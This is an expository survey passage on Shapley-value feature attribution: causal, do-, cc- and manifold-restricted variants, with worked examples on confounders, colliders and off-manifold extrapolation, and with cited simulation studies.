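On real data, they added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it separated patients from healthy people. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.859 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.855 for Kernel SHAP. For colorectal cancer, the scores were 0.627 and 0.626. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.015 and 0.028, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Predictive features also raise the score on this test whether or not they are causes. The comparison did not include Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values.

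### Tests against known effects

In October 2026, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. They simulated features with known causal links, trained a linear model on them, and calculated how much its prediction would shift if someone changed one feature in the world. They then checked whether each attribution method ranked the features in the same order as these effects.

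Their own method modifies integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a baseline to the instance. The modified method changes the path so that effects follow their causes. For features without causes in the graph, it reproduced the order almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values did nearly as well, while conditional SHAP and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. For a linear model, ordinary integrated gradients equals marginal SHAP with the baseline as the only reference row, so the result is relevant to marginal SHAP too. This is good evidence that causal Shapley values capture what they are meant to, given the right graph, although the simulation supplied both the graph and the exact mechanisms.

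Michiels and colleagues also tested their method with wrong graphs. Removing or reversing arrows made the results worse, but adding false arrows did almost no harm, probably because their fitted strength is usually small. A user who is unsure whether an arrow exists may therefore do better to include it, but being unsure of its direction is a more serious problem.

They then applied the method to data on thousands of genes, for which causal Shapley values would have taken too long to compute. In real cells exposed to interferon, an immune signal, it ranked the regulators that respond to the signal higher than ordinary integrated gradients did. The method was worse at finding the genes whose activity changed most, which tend to lie further downstream.

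### Credit for features the model never reads

Causal Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, as in the chain where the model uses only the temperature. Heskes and colleagues' version of the dummy property covers only features with neither a direct nor an indirect effect. The result therefore depends on how far back the list of causes goes. Suppose X1 causes X2 in the running example, and someone adds X0, a feature that the model does not read and that fully determines X1. Setting either X0 or X1 to 1 has the same effect on the prediction, so the two share the credit. X1 drops from 14 to 6.83, although neither the model nor the effect of setting X1 has changed. X0 also gets 6.83, and X2 gets 3.33. Marginal SHAP would be unaffected, as it was by the duplicate feature.

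This is a serious drawback for a developer looking for a fault. If a sensor gets stuck or a supplier changes the units of one column, one input changes and the rest of the record stays the same. Marginal SHAP describes this kind of change, and Sarpong and Commey recommend it for debugging. Michiels and colleagues say their causal method is not meant for debugging.

An auditor may need both marginal and causal Shapley values. Marginal SHAP correctly shows whether the moving company's hiring model uses gender. Causal Shapley values show whether being a woman lowers the predicted chance of approval through lifting ability. For a woman who can lift the weights, the causal Shapley value for gender is −0.1, all of it indirect. Conditional SHAP gave the same number, but reading that number as an effect requires the causal graph.

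The explanation a loan applicant needs depends on what they intend to do. Someone who wants to correct a mistake in the income field needs to know how the model responds to that input. Someone considering a better-paid job should also account for its effects on their savings and debts, which requires a causal graph of their finances.

Even a correct graph of an applicant's attributes may leave out how a bank reached its decision. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues describe a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men (*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, 2026). Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected without a check. They argue that her gender was the cause, and report that SHAP attributes the rejection roughly equally to gender and credit. Causal Shapley values cannot correct this with a graph of her attributes alone, because a bank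 that checked credit first, and considered gender only for people with good scores, would approve exactly the same applicants. Both banks therefore have the same function f and would get the same attributions. The graph has to include the credit check itself to distinguish them.

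## Effects on the real outcome rather than the prediction

Suppose a hospital model predicts fever from a thermometer reading and other data. If a nurse changes the recorded reading from 37 °C to 39 °C, the predicted probability of fever rises, but the patient gets no warmer. The same happens if the nurse holds the thermometer against a cup of hot tea, even though that is an intervention in the world. The fever causes the reading, so neither change affects whether the patient has a fever.

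Marginal SHAP correctly gives the reading a large share of the prediction, because the model relies on it. Causal Shapley values do the same, since they include an intervention's effects on the other features but still measure only changes in the prediction. People probably misread these values most often by assuming that a feature that changes the prediction would also change the outcome.

The mistake is easier to make with less familiar variables. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The pattern was useful for prediction, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people and sent these patients home would have put them in danger.

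### When the two effects are equal

From here on, Y is the real outcome. Zhao and Hastie observed that partial dependence, which is marginal SHAP's v({i}), has the same formula as backdoor adjustment. If the model has learned the average outcome exactly, so that f(x) = E[Y | X = x], then adjusting for all the other features gives

E[Y | do(X_i = x_i)] = E[f(x_i, X_rest)]

The left side is the average outcome if someone sets the feature in the world, and the right side is the average prediction if someone overwrites the input. They are equal if the other features block every backdoor path between X_i and Y, and none of the other features is an effect of X_i. For a real outcome, unlike a program's output, these conditions are assumptions about the world. The thermometer reading violates the first condition because the arrow from fever to the reading is a backdoor path that no other feature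 can block.

In the running example, the model is 10·X1 + 20·X1·X2, and overwriting X1 with 1 in every record raises the average prediction from 13 to 20. Suppose the model gives the exact average outcome for each combination of X1 and X2. If X2 causes X1, or the two share a hidden cause that does not otherwise affect the outcome, setting X1 to 1 in the real world also gives an average outcome of 20. If X1 causes X2, the average outcome is 26, because X2 changes as well. If the outcome causes X1, the average stays at 13. The data and the model can be the same in all these cases.

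That equation covers only one feature at a time, but marginal SHAP requires it to hold for every coalition of features. It holds for every coalition if no feature affects another, no hidden variable affects both a feature and the outcome, and the outcome doesn't affect any feature. The features may still be correlated because they share causes.

Zhao and Hastie applied the idea to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that air pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as the crime rate or the distance to the city centre, and that these features block the backdoor paths. The partial dependence plots of three models suggested that pollution hardly affects prices until it reaches a high level, when prices drop. Zhao and Hastie do not claim that the drop is causal, because a confounder missing from the data could also produce it.

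In their fuel economy example, the feature under study, a car's country of origin, affects other features such as engine size. The American cars in the dataset had engines more than twice as large on average as the Japanese ones. Japanese cars were far more economical overall, but only slightly more so in a model that held engine size and the other features fixed. This smaller difference is the part of the effect that does not pass through those features, so it does not measure the whole effect of origin.

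Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask whether a feature that moves the prediction is at least a direct cause of the outcome. They switch a yes/no feature from 0 to 1, keep all other inputs the same, and average the change in the prediction over the dataset. In the running example, the average is 20 for X1 and 10 for X2, equal to the rises in their partial dependence curves. According to their main theorem, a nonzero average identifies a direct cause if the model reproduces the outcome's probabilities exactly, the data include all relevant variables and contain no accidental independences, and no feature is an effect of the outcome. The result is easier to apply than most causal methods because users do not need a graph of how the features affect one another.

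The theorem's further claim that a zero average rules out a direct cause is too strong, because effects can cancel. If a drug raises the risk of a side effect by ten percentage points in half the patients and lowers it by ten percentage points in the rest, the average effect is zero even though the drug affects everyone.

Hidden variables are a bigger problem in practice. A model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales, without data on the weather, will predict more drownings if someone raises the sales figure. Cheng and colleagues accept some such features as stand-ins for a hidden direct cause, including effects of that cause, which they call proxies. Accepting them suits an expert checking whether a model relies on sensible information, but not someone who plans to act on the feature. For example, a thermometer reading is a proxy for fever in a model that predicts dehydration, but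 warming the thermometer would not cause dehydration.

### The subscriber-retention example

The SHAP documentation warns against this misreading in a detailed article by Dillon, LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg and colleagues, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription business and train a boosted-tree model on eight features to predict who will renew. They leave out of the model's data how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has encountered. Because they wrote the simulation, they know each feature's true effect on renewal and can compare it with the SHAP values.

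| Feature | SHAP values as the feature rises | True effect on renewal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Rise | None | Customers who need the product use it more, so they find and report more bugs |
| Discount | Fall | Small increase | Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested |
| Ad spend | Rise | None | The company advertises more to heavy users and after recent upgrades |
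| Sales calls | Rise too little | Increase | Part of the effect goes to another feature, interactions with the customer |
| Economy | Rise | Increase | The economy is unrelated to the other features and to the hidden variables |

The top three features by SHAP importance were the discount, ad spend and bugs reported. A manager who read their SHAP values as effects would mistakenly cut discounts, buy more advertising and perhaps treat bugs as beneficial. The code passes no background data to the explainer, so current versions of the package compute path-dependent values instead of marginal SHAP. Marginal SHAP would not solve the problem, because the misleading relationships are in the model itself.

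The discount and ad spend mislead for different reasons. Product need affects both the discount and renewal, and the model has no data on it. Ad spend depends on usage and recent upgrades, which are both in the data. A model that had learned the average outcome exactly would ignore ad spend, because it adds no information once those two are known. But the training method favours simple models, so the model uses ad spend as a summary of two real causes of renewal. Good predictions are therefore not enough to show that a model meets Zhao and Hastie's requirement of being close to the true relationship.

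Double machine learning can correct the estimate for ad spend. It uses three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from its possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the errors of the first model predict the errors of the second.

If advertising affects renewal, customers who received more advertising than expected from their usage and upgrades should also renew more often than expected. Dillon and colleagues found no evidence that they do (P = 0.85), which agrees with the simulation. For the discount, the same method estimated a large negative effect when the true effect was small and positive, because it can adjust only for recorded confounders and nobody recorded product need. To estimate the discount's effect, the company would need to randomise some discounts or find a source of variation in them that is unrelated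 to product need.

*Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) also reports success on real data, where double machine learning with several confounders gave an effect with the correct sign. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because the true effect in real sales data is usually unknown, and "correct" presumably means the sign retailers would expect.

One can also apply SHAP to a model of an effect rather than of the outcome. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, do this with data from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th among the features that predicted how long people stayed unemployed, but second among those that predicted how much the bonus changed that time. The second ranking may not be reliable, since the estimated effect for one typical participant varied widely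 when Georgiades and Varnava repeated the analysis with different random splits of the data. Even a reliable ranking would show which features predict the response to the bonus, not that having one dependent changes it.

### do-Shapley values

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the prediction with the real outcome in the value function:

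v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Do-Shapley values are the Shapley values of a function that gives, for each set of features S, the average outcome if someone sets those features to the instance's values in the world. They equal the causal Shapley values of the prediction if the model gives the average outcome exactly, no hidden variable affects both a feature and the outcome, and the outcome affects no feature. Some papers use the two names interchangeably, but the values can differ greatly when these conditions fail.

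Suppose X2 in the running example is a gauge reading that always matches a hidden condition. The condition affects the outcome, but the gauge does not. X1 affects the outcome as before and shares a common cause with the hidden condition. The model still predicts the outcome perfectly from X1 and the reading.

| | Marginal SHAP | do-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 13 | 13 |
| v(1) | 20 | 20 |
| v(2) | 15 | 13 |
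| v(both) | 30 | 20 |
| Share of X1 | 11 | 7 |
| Share of X2 | 6 | 0 |

The do-Shapley values add up to 7 instead of 17. People who naturally have the values (1, 1) have an average outcome of 30, but setting X1 and the gauge to 1 for everyone gives an average of 20. Ten of the 17 points that marginal SHAP divides among the features therefore come from the features' association with the hidden condition.

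Jung and colleagues justify do-Shapley values with four axioms. The features' shares must add up to the effect of setting all the features. A feature that never affects the outcome, whatever the other features are set to, gets zero. Two features with the same effect in every context get equal shares. The shares of any set of features must together approximate the effect of setting that set, in a weighted least-squares fit. Jung and colleagues prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy all four, and stress that their theorem, unlike Shapley's, does not take the value function as given. But the axioms refer to E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], so they build in the choice of value function. They describe what someone who wants effects on the outcome should ask for, but do not show that other users should want the same.

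### What the data can identify

Researchers can't set real features as freely as a model's inputs, so they usually have to estimate do-Shapley values from observational data and a causal graph. An effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables uniquely determine it. For do-Shapley values, the effect of setting each of the 2^n coalitions of n features must be identifiable.

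Jung and colleagues show that all the effects are identifiable if no variable is linked to one of its direct effects by a hidden common cause or a chain of hidden common causes. A computer can check this condition quickly. The subscription company's data don't meet it, because product need is a hidden common cause of the discount and renewal, and the discount directly affects renewal. Jung and colleagues use the same example to motivate their method, but in their version product need is recorded. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, prove a simpler rule that if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable, so are the effects of all coalitions. For 20 features, this means 20 checks instead of about a million.

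The salary example in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* shows what the calculation involves. Age is the variable that gets zero from marginal SHAP because it affects salary only through the other two, education and seniority. Education also affects seniority, but for the coalition containing only education, marginal SHAP leaves seniority as it was. Conditional SHAP lets seniority follow education, but it changes the distribution of age too, as if awarding people a degree could make them older or younger. The correct value lets seniority respond and keeps age as it is in the population:

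E[Y | do(education = e)] = Σ over a of E[Y | education = e, age = a] × P(age = a)

Other coalitions need other formulas, and Jung and colleagues' approach requires trained models for the terms in each one. The method in the 2025 paper instead trains a single structural causal model, a set of functions that each generate one variable from its direct causes and random noise. Once these functions reproduce the observed data, a program can simulate any intervention by replacing a variable's function with a fixed value. The simulation gives the right answer for every identifiable effect if the graph is correct and the functions fit the data well. In tests on simulated data with known do-Shapley values, flexible models came close to the correct values and a linear one did poorly. The method is sensitive to errors in the graph, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

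The graph also makes many coalitions redundant. Setting education and seniority blocks every path from age to salary, so adding age to the coalition cannot change v. The paper's method uses this to avoid repeated calculations. On random graphs with few arrows, it could skip up to about 90% of the coalitions. The saving was much smaller in a test with 100 features, where explaining one case took 21 minutes instead of 26.

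Witter and colleagues group coalitions that must have the same value and compute that value once per group, which gives exact do-Shapley values in time proportional to the number of groups. If the features form a single chain that ends in the outcome, the number of groups grows linearly with the number of features. If every feature acts directly on the outcome, each coalition is its own group, so grouping saves no time. When there are too many groups to compute, their method samples from different groups, and its estimates were often far more accurate than those of general-purpose methods.

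All these methods explain an average outcome, but an employee may want to know why she earns what she does. If she earns $5,000 more than the average for people with her characteristics, the features can't account for the difference. The 2025 paper shows that one can assign this difference to random noise, by treating the noise as an extra feature, if the noise is simply added to the outcome and no hidden variable confounds it.

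### Colliders and suppressors

The examples so far involve missing confounders, or effects that pass through other features. Adding a feature to the analysis can also create a misleading association where there was none. *cc-Shapley* illustrates this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading G depends on the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast (C), on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), and on random noise U:

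G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

In this simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but both raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider, or common effect. Among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast already explains the high reading. Breakfast is a suppressor, a variable that is unrelated to diabetes by itself but improves the prediction by accounting for some of the variation in glucose.

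Without knowing a patient's glucose reading or carbohydrate intake at breakfast, the formula gives a 15% probability of diabetes. For a patient with a glucose reading of 150 and a carbohydrate intake of 100, knowing only the intake leaves the probability at 15%, knowing only the glucose reading raises it to 92.2%, and knowing both gives 56.6%. Carbohydrate intake therefore does not change the probability if it is added first and lowers it by 35.6 points if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −17.8 points, and the Shapley value for glucose is 59.4 points.

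These are conditional SHAP values for a model that predicts diabetes as well as possible. Marginal SHAP would also give this breakfast a negative value, because the model's output falls as the carbohydrate figure rises. The marginal values correctly describe how the model uses breakfast, and the conditional values correctly describe how our estimate should change when we learn about it, although the paper calls such attributions incorrect. It would be a mistake to conclude from either that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

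Dillon and colleagues advise that when the causal graph is uncertain, controlling for a feature is generally safer than leaving it out. The breakfast example is an exception, because an analyst who controlled for glucose when estimating the effect of breakfast on diabetes would find a protective effect that does not exist.

The paper's remedy is to observe the feature under study but set the others with the do-operator. A feature's contribution to S becomes

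E[Y | X_i = x_i, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Setting glucose to 150 removes the arrows into it, so breakfast no longer provides any information about diabetes and its value is zero. The value for glucose stays at 59.4 points because nothing causes breakfast in this graph, so setting breakfast is the same as observing it. The two values no longer add up to the 41.6-point change in probability, which the paper accepts as a drawback of treating the feature under study differently from the rest.

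do-Shapley values are zero for both features, since neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes in this example. That is the right answer for someone who wants to prevent the disease, but it would not help a doctor who wants to know which measurement points to a diagnosis. cc-Shapley values keep the credit for glucose, so they cannot be read as effects on the outcome either. Like the thermometer reading, glucose is evidence of the condition, and changing it would not remove the condition.

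Collider bias can also hide a real cause. In a second simulation, body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, and two blood-sugar measurements depend on both BMI and diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values for a high BMI were negative because, among people with the same blood sugar, a high BMI explains part of the reading, so diabetes is less likely. The cc-Shapley values for a high BMI were positive, consistent with BMI raising the risk of diabetes.

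The paper also tests the method on real measurements of eight proteins, predicting the level of one, PKA, from the others. Considered alone, a high level of the protein PKC was associated with slightly more PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive. This would be expected if colliders had distorted the ordinary values, but it does not prove that they had, because the correct attributions for the real data are unknown.

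## Input combinations that never occur in the data

Marginal SHAP runs the model on mixtures of the instance and a reference record, and some of these mixtures describe people who could not exist. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. If the instance is a pregnant woman and half of the reference records belong to men, half of the mixtures for the coalition containing only pregnancy describe pregnant men.

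In the running example, where the model is 10·X1 + 20·X1·X2, the mixtures are unusual but do occur. Among real cases with X1 = 1, a fifth have X2 = 0, compared with half of the records used to compute v(1). The model was trained on such cases, so its output of 10 for (1, 0) has some basis. If X1 and X2 were always equal, the training data would contain only (0, 0), with an outcome of 0, and (1, 1), with an outcome of 30. The trained model would still return numbers for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the attributions would depend on them.

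Kumar and colleagues object that a model has learned little about such inputs, so its outputs for them may be irrelevant to explaining a real case. They conclude that intervening on some of a case's features is "inherently misleading". Many papers call these inputs "off-manifold", because strongly dependent features confine real cases to a thin region, or manifold, within the space of possible inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that tends to output "dog" when many random pixels are black. If the absent pixels are set to black, this tendency may strongly affect the explanation for a photograph of a dog.

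### Where the model begins

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the objection with a model whose inputs are X1, X2 and an engineered feature X3 = X1·X2. For the coalition of X1 and X2, marginal SHAP keeps this instance's X1 and X2 but takes X3 from another record, so X3 almost never equals their product.

Whether this is a problem depends on where X3 is computed. If the program receives X1 and X2 and computes X3 itself, nobody can set X3 separately, so the model is a function of two inputs and includes the multiplication. As with the debt-to-income ratio, either choice of inputs is legitimate, but the attributions differ.

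Suppose X1 and X2 are independent with mean zero, X3 is their product, and the model returns X3. For an instance with X1 = 2 and X2 = 3, the prediction is 6 and the average prediction is 0. With all three as inputs, X3 gets all 6 points. With only X1 and X2 as inputs, setting either one to its value in the instance leaves the average at 0, but setting both raises it to 6, so each gets 3 points. The two-input version also avoids impossible records, since any value of X1 can occur with any value of X2.

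The choice matters more if training produces a stranger function, such as 5·X3 − 4·X1·X2. This model also returns the product for every real record, but it returns −24 for the input (2, 3, 0). If the program computes X3 itself, that input can never reach the model, and an explanation that includes it describes an experiment nobody can run on the program. If an outside supplier sends X3, a faulty file could contain that record.

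Moving the boundary also helps when a program splits a category into several yes/no columns. If marital status counts as one input, no mixed record is both single and married. But this works only when a program creates the dependence. Age and years of work experience are dependent because of how people live, and an applicant enters both on the form.

### Four models that agree on every real case

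Suppose two features are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the instance being explained is (1, 1). The four models in the table all return 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), so we cannot distinguish them by testing on real cases. The average prediction is 0.5, so SHAP divides the remaining 0.5 between the two features.

| Model | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Marginal SHAP (X1, X2) | Conditional SHAP (X1, X2) |
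|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x_2 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (x_1 + x_2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 11·x_1 − 10·x_2 | 11 | −10 | (5.5, −5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

In the last model, setting X1 to 1 while X2 varies raises the average output from 0.5 to 11 − 5 = 6, a contribution of 5.5. Setting X2 to 1 while X1 varies lowers it to 5.5 − 10 = −4.5, a contribution of −5. The model is linear, so these contributions are the same whichever feature is set first. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25 in all four models, for the same reason as in Janzing and colleagues' example of two identical features.

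All four models have the form x_1 + c·(x_2 − x_1), with c equal to 0, 1, ½ and −10. Since x_2 − x_1 is zero for every real case, changing c doesn't affect any real prediction. The marginal SHAP values are (1 − c)/2 and c/2, so they can be any two numbers that add up to 0.5. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the general point that if d hidden variables determine n features almost exactly, the features satisfy n − d equations, and one can add multiples of these equations to a model without changing its output on the data.

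The marginal SHAP values differ because the four functions differ. For the input (1, 0), the first model returns 1 and the last returns 11. The data contain no information about c, so the training method determines it. For example, a penalty on squared coefficients favours the third model. Values of 5.5 and −5 are therefore not evidence that the two features have opposite effects on the outcome.

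The conditional values have a similar limitation. They correctly show that both features carry the same information, but someone choosing which of the four models to install would not learn from these values that one of them returns 11 if the second input fails and reads 0.

### How models behave away from their training data

Perfectly equal features are rare, so the practical question is how far trained models go wrong when features are only strongly dependent. Hooker and colleagues studied this with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's error grows. Like marginal SHAP, it breaks the links between a feature and the others. They simulated an outcome from ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

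y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0·x_6 + 0.5·x_7 + 0.8·x_8 + 1.2·x_9 + 1.5·x_10 + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. In repeated simulations with 2,000 cases each, they trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, then ranked the features by importance for each model. When all features were independent, all three rankings followed the order of the coefficients. When x_1 and x_2 had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking for the linear regression kept this order. For the forest and the network, x_1 and x_2 ranked above x_3, x_4 and x_5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x_9, which has a larger one.

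In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x_1 and x_2 to 0.8, then varied the number of cases from 100 to 5,000 along with the correlation. As the samples grew, the overstatement disappeared when the correlation was weak and shrank when it was strong.

A simpler simulation shows how the forest goes wrong. The outcome was x_1 plus a little noise, and x_2 had no effect but was strongly correlated with x_1. An input with a high x_1 and a low x_2 therefore has almost no training cases nearby. Each tree can only return an average of training outcomes, and its splits determine whether it uses cases where both features are high or cases where both are low. As a result, the forest's output for such inputs changes with x_2, although the outcome does not. The problem with the neural networks was that those trained on different samples disagreed much more away from the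 data.

This is good evidence that shuffling can mislead someone who uses a trained model to learn about the real relationship. Hooker and colleagues say they want to learn about that relationship, and they distinguish this from an audit, which takes a model as fixed and summarises its behaviour. In an audit, a measure that reflects the forest's response to x_2 is correct, because the forest does respond that way. The linear regression did well partly because, at a correlation of 0.9, 2,000 cases contain enough information to estimate both coefficients. If the features were always equal, as in the four-model example, the data could not determine the two coefficients separately.

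Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the main simulation. Strong correlation again raised the importance of x_1 and x_2 in the random forest, but their importance in the neural network stayed close to its value for independent features, so the problem in networks may depend on how they are trained. The paper also defines correct importance differently from Hooker and colleagues, counting only the information that a feature does not share with the others. By this definition, the correct importance of x_1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, and ordinary shuffling overstates x_1 even in a model that has learned the true coefficients. That overstatement comes from the definition rather than from extrapolation.

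Borgonovo and colleagues also measured the effect on SHAP values, using the Boston housing data. They trained a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features, a neural network and a random forest. The regression predicted new cases best, explaining about 92% of the variance in price, compared with 85% and 80% for the other two. But its SHAP values were implausible. For one house with a market value of $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, and the property-tax feature had a SHAP value of $448,000. Since the average price is about $22,500, the SHAP values of the other features must add up to roughly −$465,000. The mixed records used to compute these values included one for which the model predicted a price of about −$1,000,000.

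As in the fourth model above, large effects cancel on real cases but not on mixed records. The prediction of −1,000 and the share of 448 are correct for what the regression does with the mixed records, but they are useless for explaining why this house is cheap. Good accuracy on new cases did not reveal the problem, because those cases came from the same distribution as the training data.

Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation had little effect overall on the neural network and the random forest. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on the type of model. A forest averages training outcomes, so it cannot return a price far outside the training range, but a regression with interactions can do so by multiplying two badly matched values.

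Frye and colleagues tested explanations for outlier detection, which depends on the relations between features. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual cases, and it identified every outlier. They counted an explanation as correct if the first five features received the five largest shares.

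By this standard, marginal SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. The mixing itself creates outliers, because combining values from a case near 0 with values from a case near 1 breaks the pattern the detector checks for. Marginal SHAP can then credit the fifteen ordinary features with a mismatch that was not in the original case.

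This result is more damaging to marginal SHAP than the house-price example, because the isolation forest worked perfectly on real data and the correct answer came from the simulation. The criticism still depends on the user wanting to know which features depart from the normal pattern. Impossible cases are a poor reference for that purpose because they don't show what is normal.

### Reasons to query the model anyway

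None of these results affects the derivation that marginal SHAP measures interventions on a model's inputs, which requires only that the program return an output for every input it accepts. Overwriting one field in a record is a real operation, and the model's output for the new record is a real output, even if the record describes an imaginary person, such as a pregnant man. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* acknowledges the off-manifold problem but maintains that interventions give important insight into a model, for example when someone wants to detect bias.

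A model may also receive strange inputs after deployment because of typing errors, stuck sensors or columns in the wrong units. New combinations can become common when the world changes, for example when a company that has always given two benefits together starts to offer them separately. For a developer who expects such changes, it is important whether a model returns 1 or 11 for (1, 0), and conditional SHAP doesn't show the difference.

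This reply justifies testing unusual inputs, but not the weights that marginal SHAP gives them. In the four-model example, half of the records used to compute v(1) are (1, 0), whereas typing errors might produce that combination once in 10,000 records. Random mixtures also don't resemble the combinations that a particular change in the world would produce. Frye and colleagues similarly call marginal SHAP an uncontrolled way to study how a model depends on its inputs. A developer worried about a stuck sensor can set that sensor to the stuck value in real records and look at the outputs, without averaging them with thousands of unrelated mixtures.

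Slack and others (2020), cited by Kumar and colleagues, showed that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can make its explanations misleading about how it treats real people. A favourable marginal SHAP report is therefore weak evidence when the model's owner has an interest in the result, and an auditor should also examine the model's decisions on real cases.

### Keeping the queries close to the data

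Several methods try to limit the influence of unrealistic inputs. Frye and colleagues recommend conditional SHAP, which they call "on-manifold", because it averages only over cases that can occur. Its main drawback is that it lacks the dummy property. Its explanations also reflect more of what the data contain. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes/no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional SHAP values, averaged over people. Conditional SHAP thus showed which answers predicted LSD use, including through the information they carry about other answers.

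Estimation is also difficult. One of Frye and colleagues' two methods uses regression, and Yeh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible regression model averages over the records in the dataset that match the instance exactly on S. If each of the instance's values is unique, as often happens with continuous measurements, the only match is the instance itself. Then v(S) equals f(x) for every coalition except the empty one, and the first feature to join gets the whole difference between f(x) and the average prediction. After averaging over all orders, every feature gets the same share, whatever the model does. Restricting the regression model's flexibility can prevent this, but the explanation then depends on that restriction.

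*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a method called ManifoldShap, which keeps the intervention and discards results that fall outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

If the intervention is on the model's inputs, the calculation starts with the same mixed records as marginal SHAP. The method then averages the model's outputs over the records that a classifier places in Z. Z can be the region where the data's probability density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that contains, say, 99.9% of the probability. If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ, however much the models differ elsewhere, because both values are averages over Z.

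The drawback is that someone has to choose Z. In the running example, each of the two mixed combinations has a probability of 10%. If Z contains every combination with a probability above 5%, nothing is discarded, and X1 and X2 get their marginal SHAP values of 11 and 6. If the threshold is 15%, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) remain. Then v(none) is 15, every other coalition has the value 30, and each feature gets 7.5. The model and the data are the same, but X1 no longer gets more than X2, and the total has dropped from 17 to 15.

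ManifoldShap can also lose the dummy property. In the four-model example, if Z contains only the two real combinations, setting either feature to 1 leaves (1, 1) as the only permitted record. All four models then get the conditional values of 0.25 and 0.25, including the two that ignore a feature. With the engineered feature X3 = X1·X2, a mixed record almost never satisfies the equation exactly, so Z must allow some tolerance, which the user has to choose.

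The 2023 paper tests this trade-off on a function that returns X1 and ignores X2, which has a correlation of 0.85 with X1. Interventional Shapley values, the family that includes marginal SHAP, never gave X2 the larger share in 500 cases. ManifoldShap did so in 4% of cases and conditional SHAP in more than 30%. A second test adds 5·X2 to the function, but only outside a region estimated to contain 99.9% of the probability. Interventional values then gave X2 the larger share in more than half of the cases, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

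A change that affects about one real case in a thousand can therefore reverse the ranking for most cases. But the experiment used functions chosen to show this, so it isn't evidence of how often trained models behave that way. It also uses the original function as the standard for judging the altered one, which suits a user who cares only about behaviour inside the region.

Yeh and colleagues take a different approach, called Joint Baseline Shapley. They replace the absent features with the values of a baseline b and multiply the model's output by the probability density p of the resulting record:

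v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) × p(x_S, b_rest)

This value function weights each model output by the density of its input, so the output for an impossible record contributes zero. It needs no classifier or threshold to exclude such records. Yeh and colleagues prove that it is the only value function that satisfies their axioms, which include robustness to changes in the model where data are scarce. A second version averages over many baselines.

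However, the shares no longer add up to the difference between two predictions. In the running example with the baseline (0, 0), v(1) is 10 × 0.1 = 1, v(2) is 0 and v(both) is 30 × 0.4 = 12. X1 gets 6.5 and X2 gets 5.5, a total of 12, although the model's output rises by 30. The total credit is therefore larger for a common combination of features than for a rare one with the same prediction.

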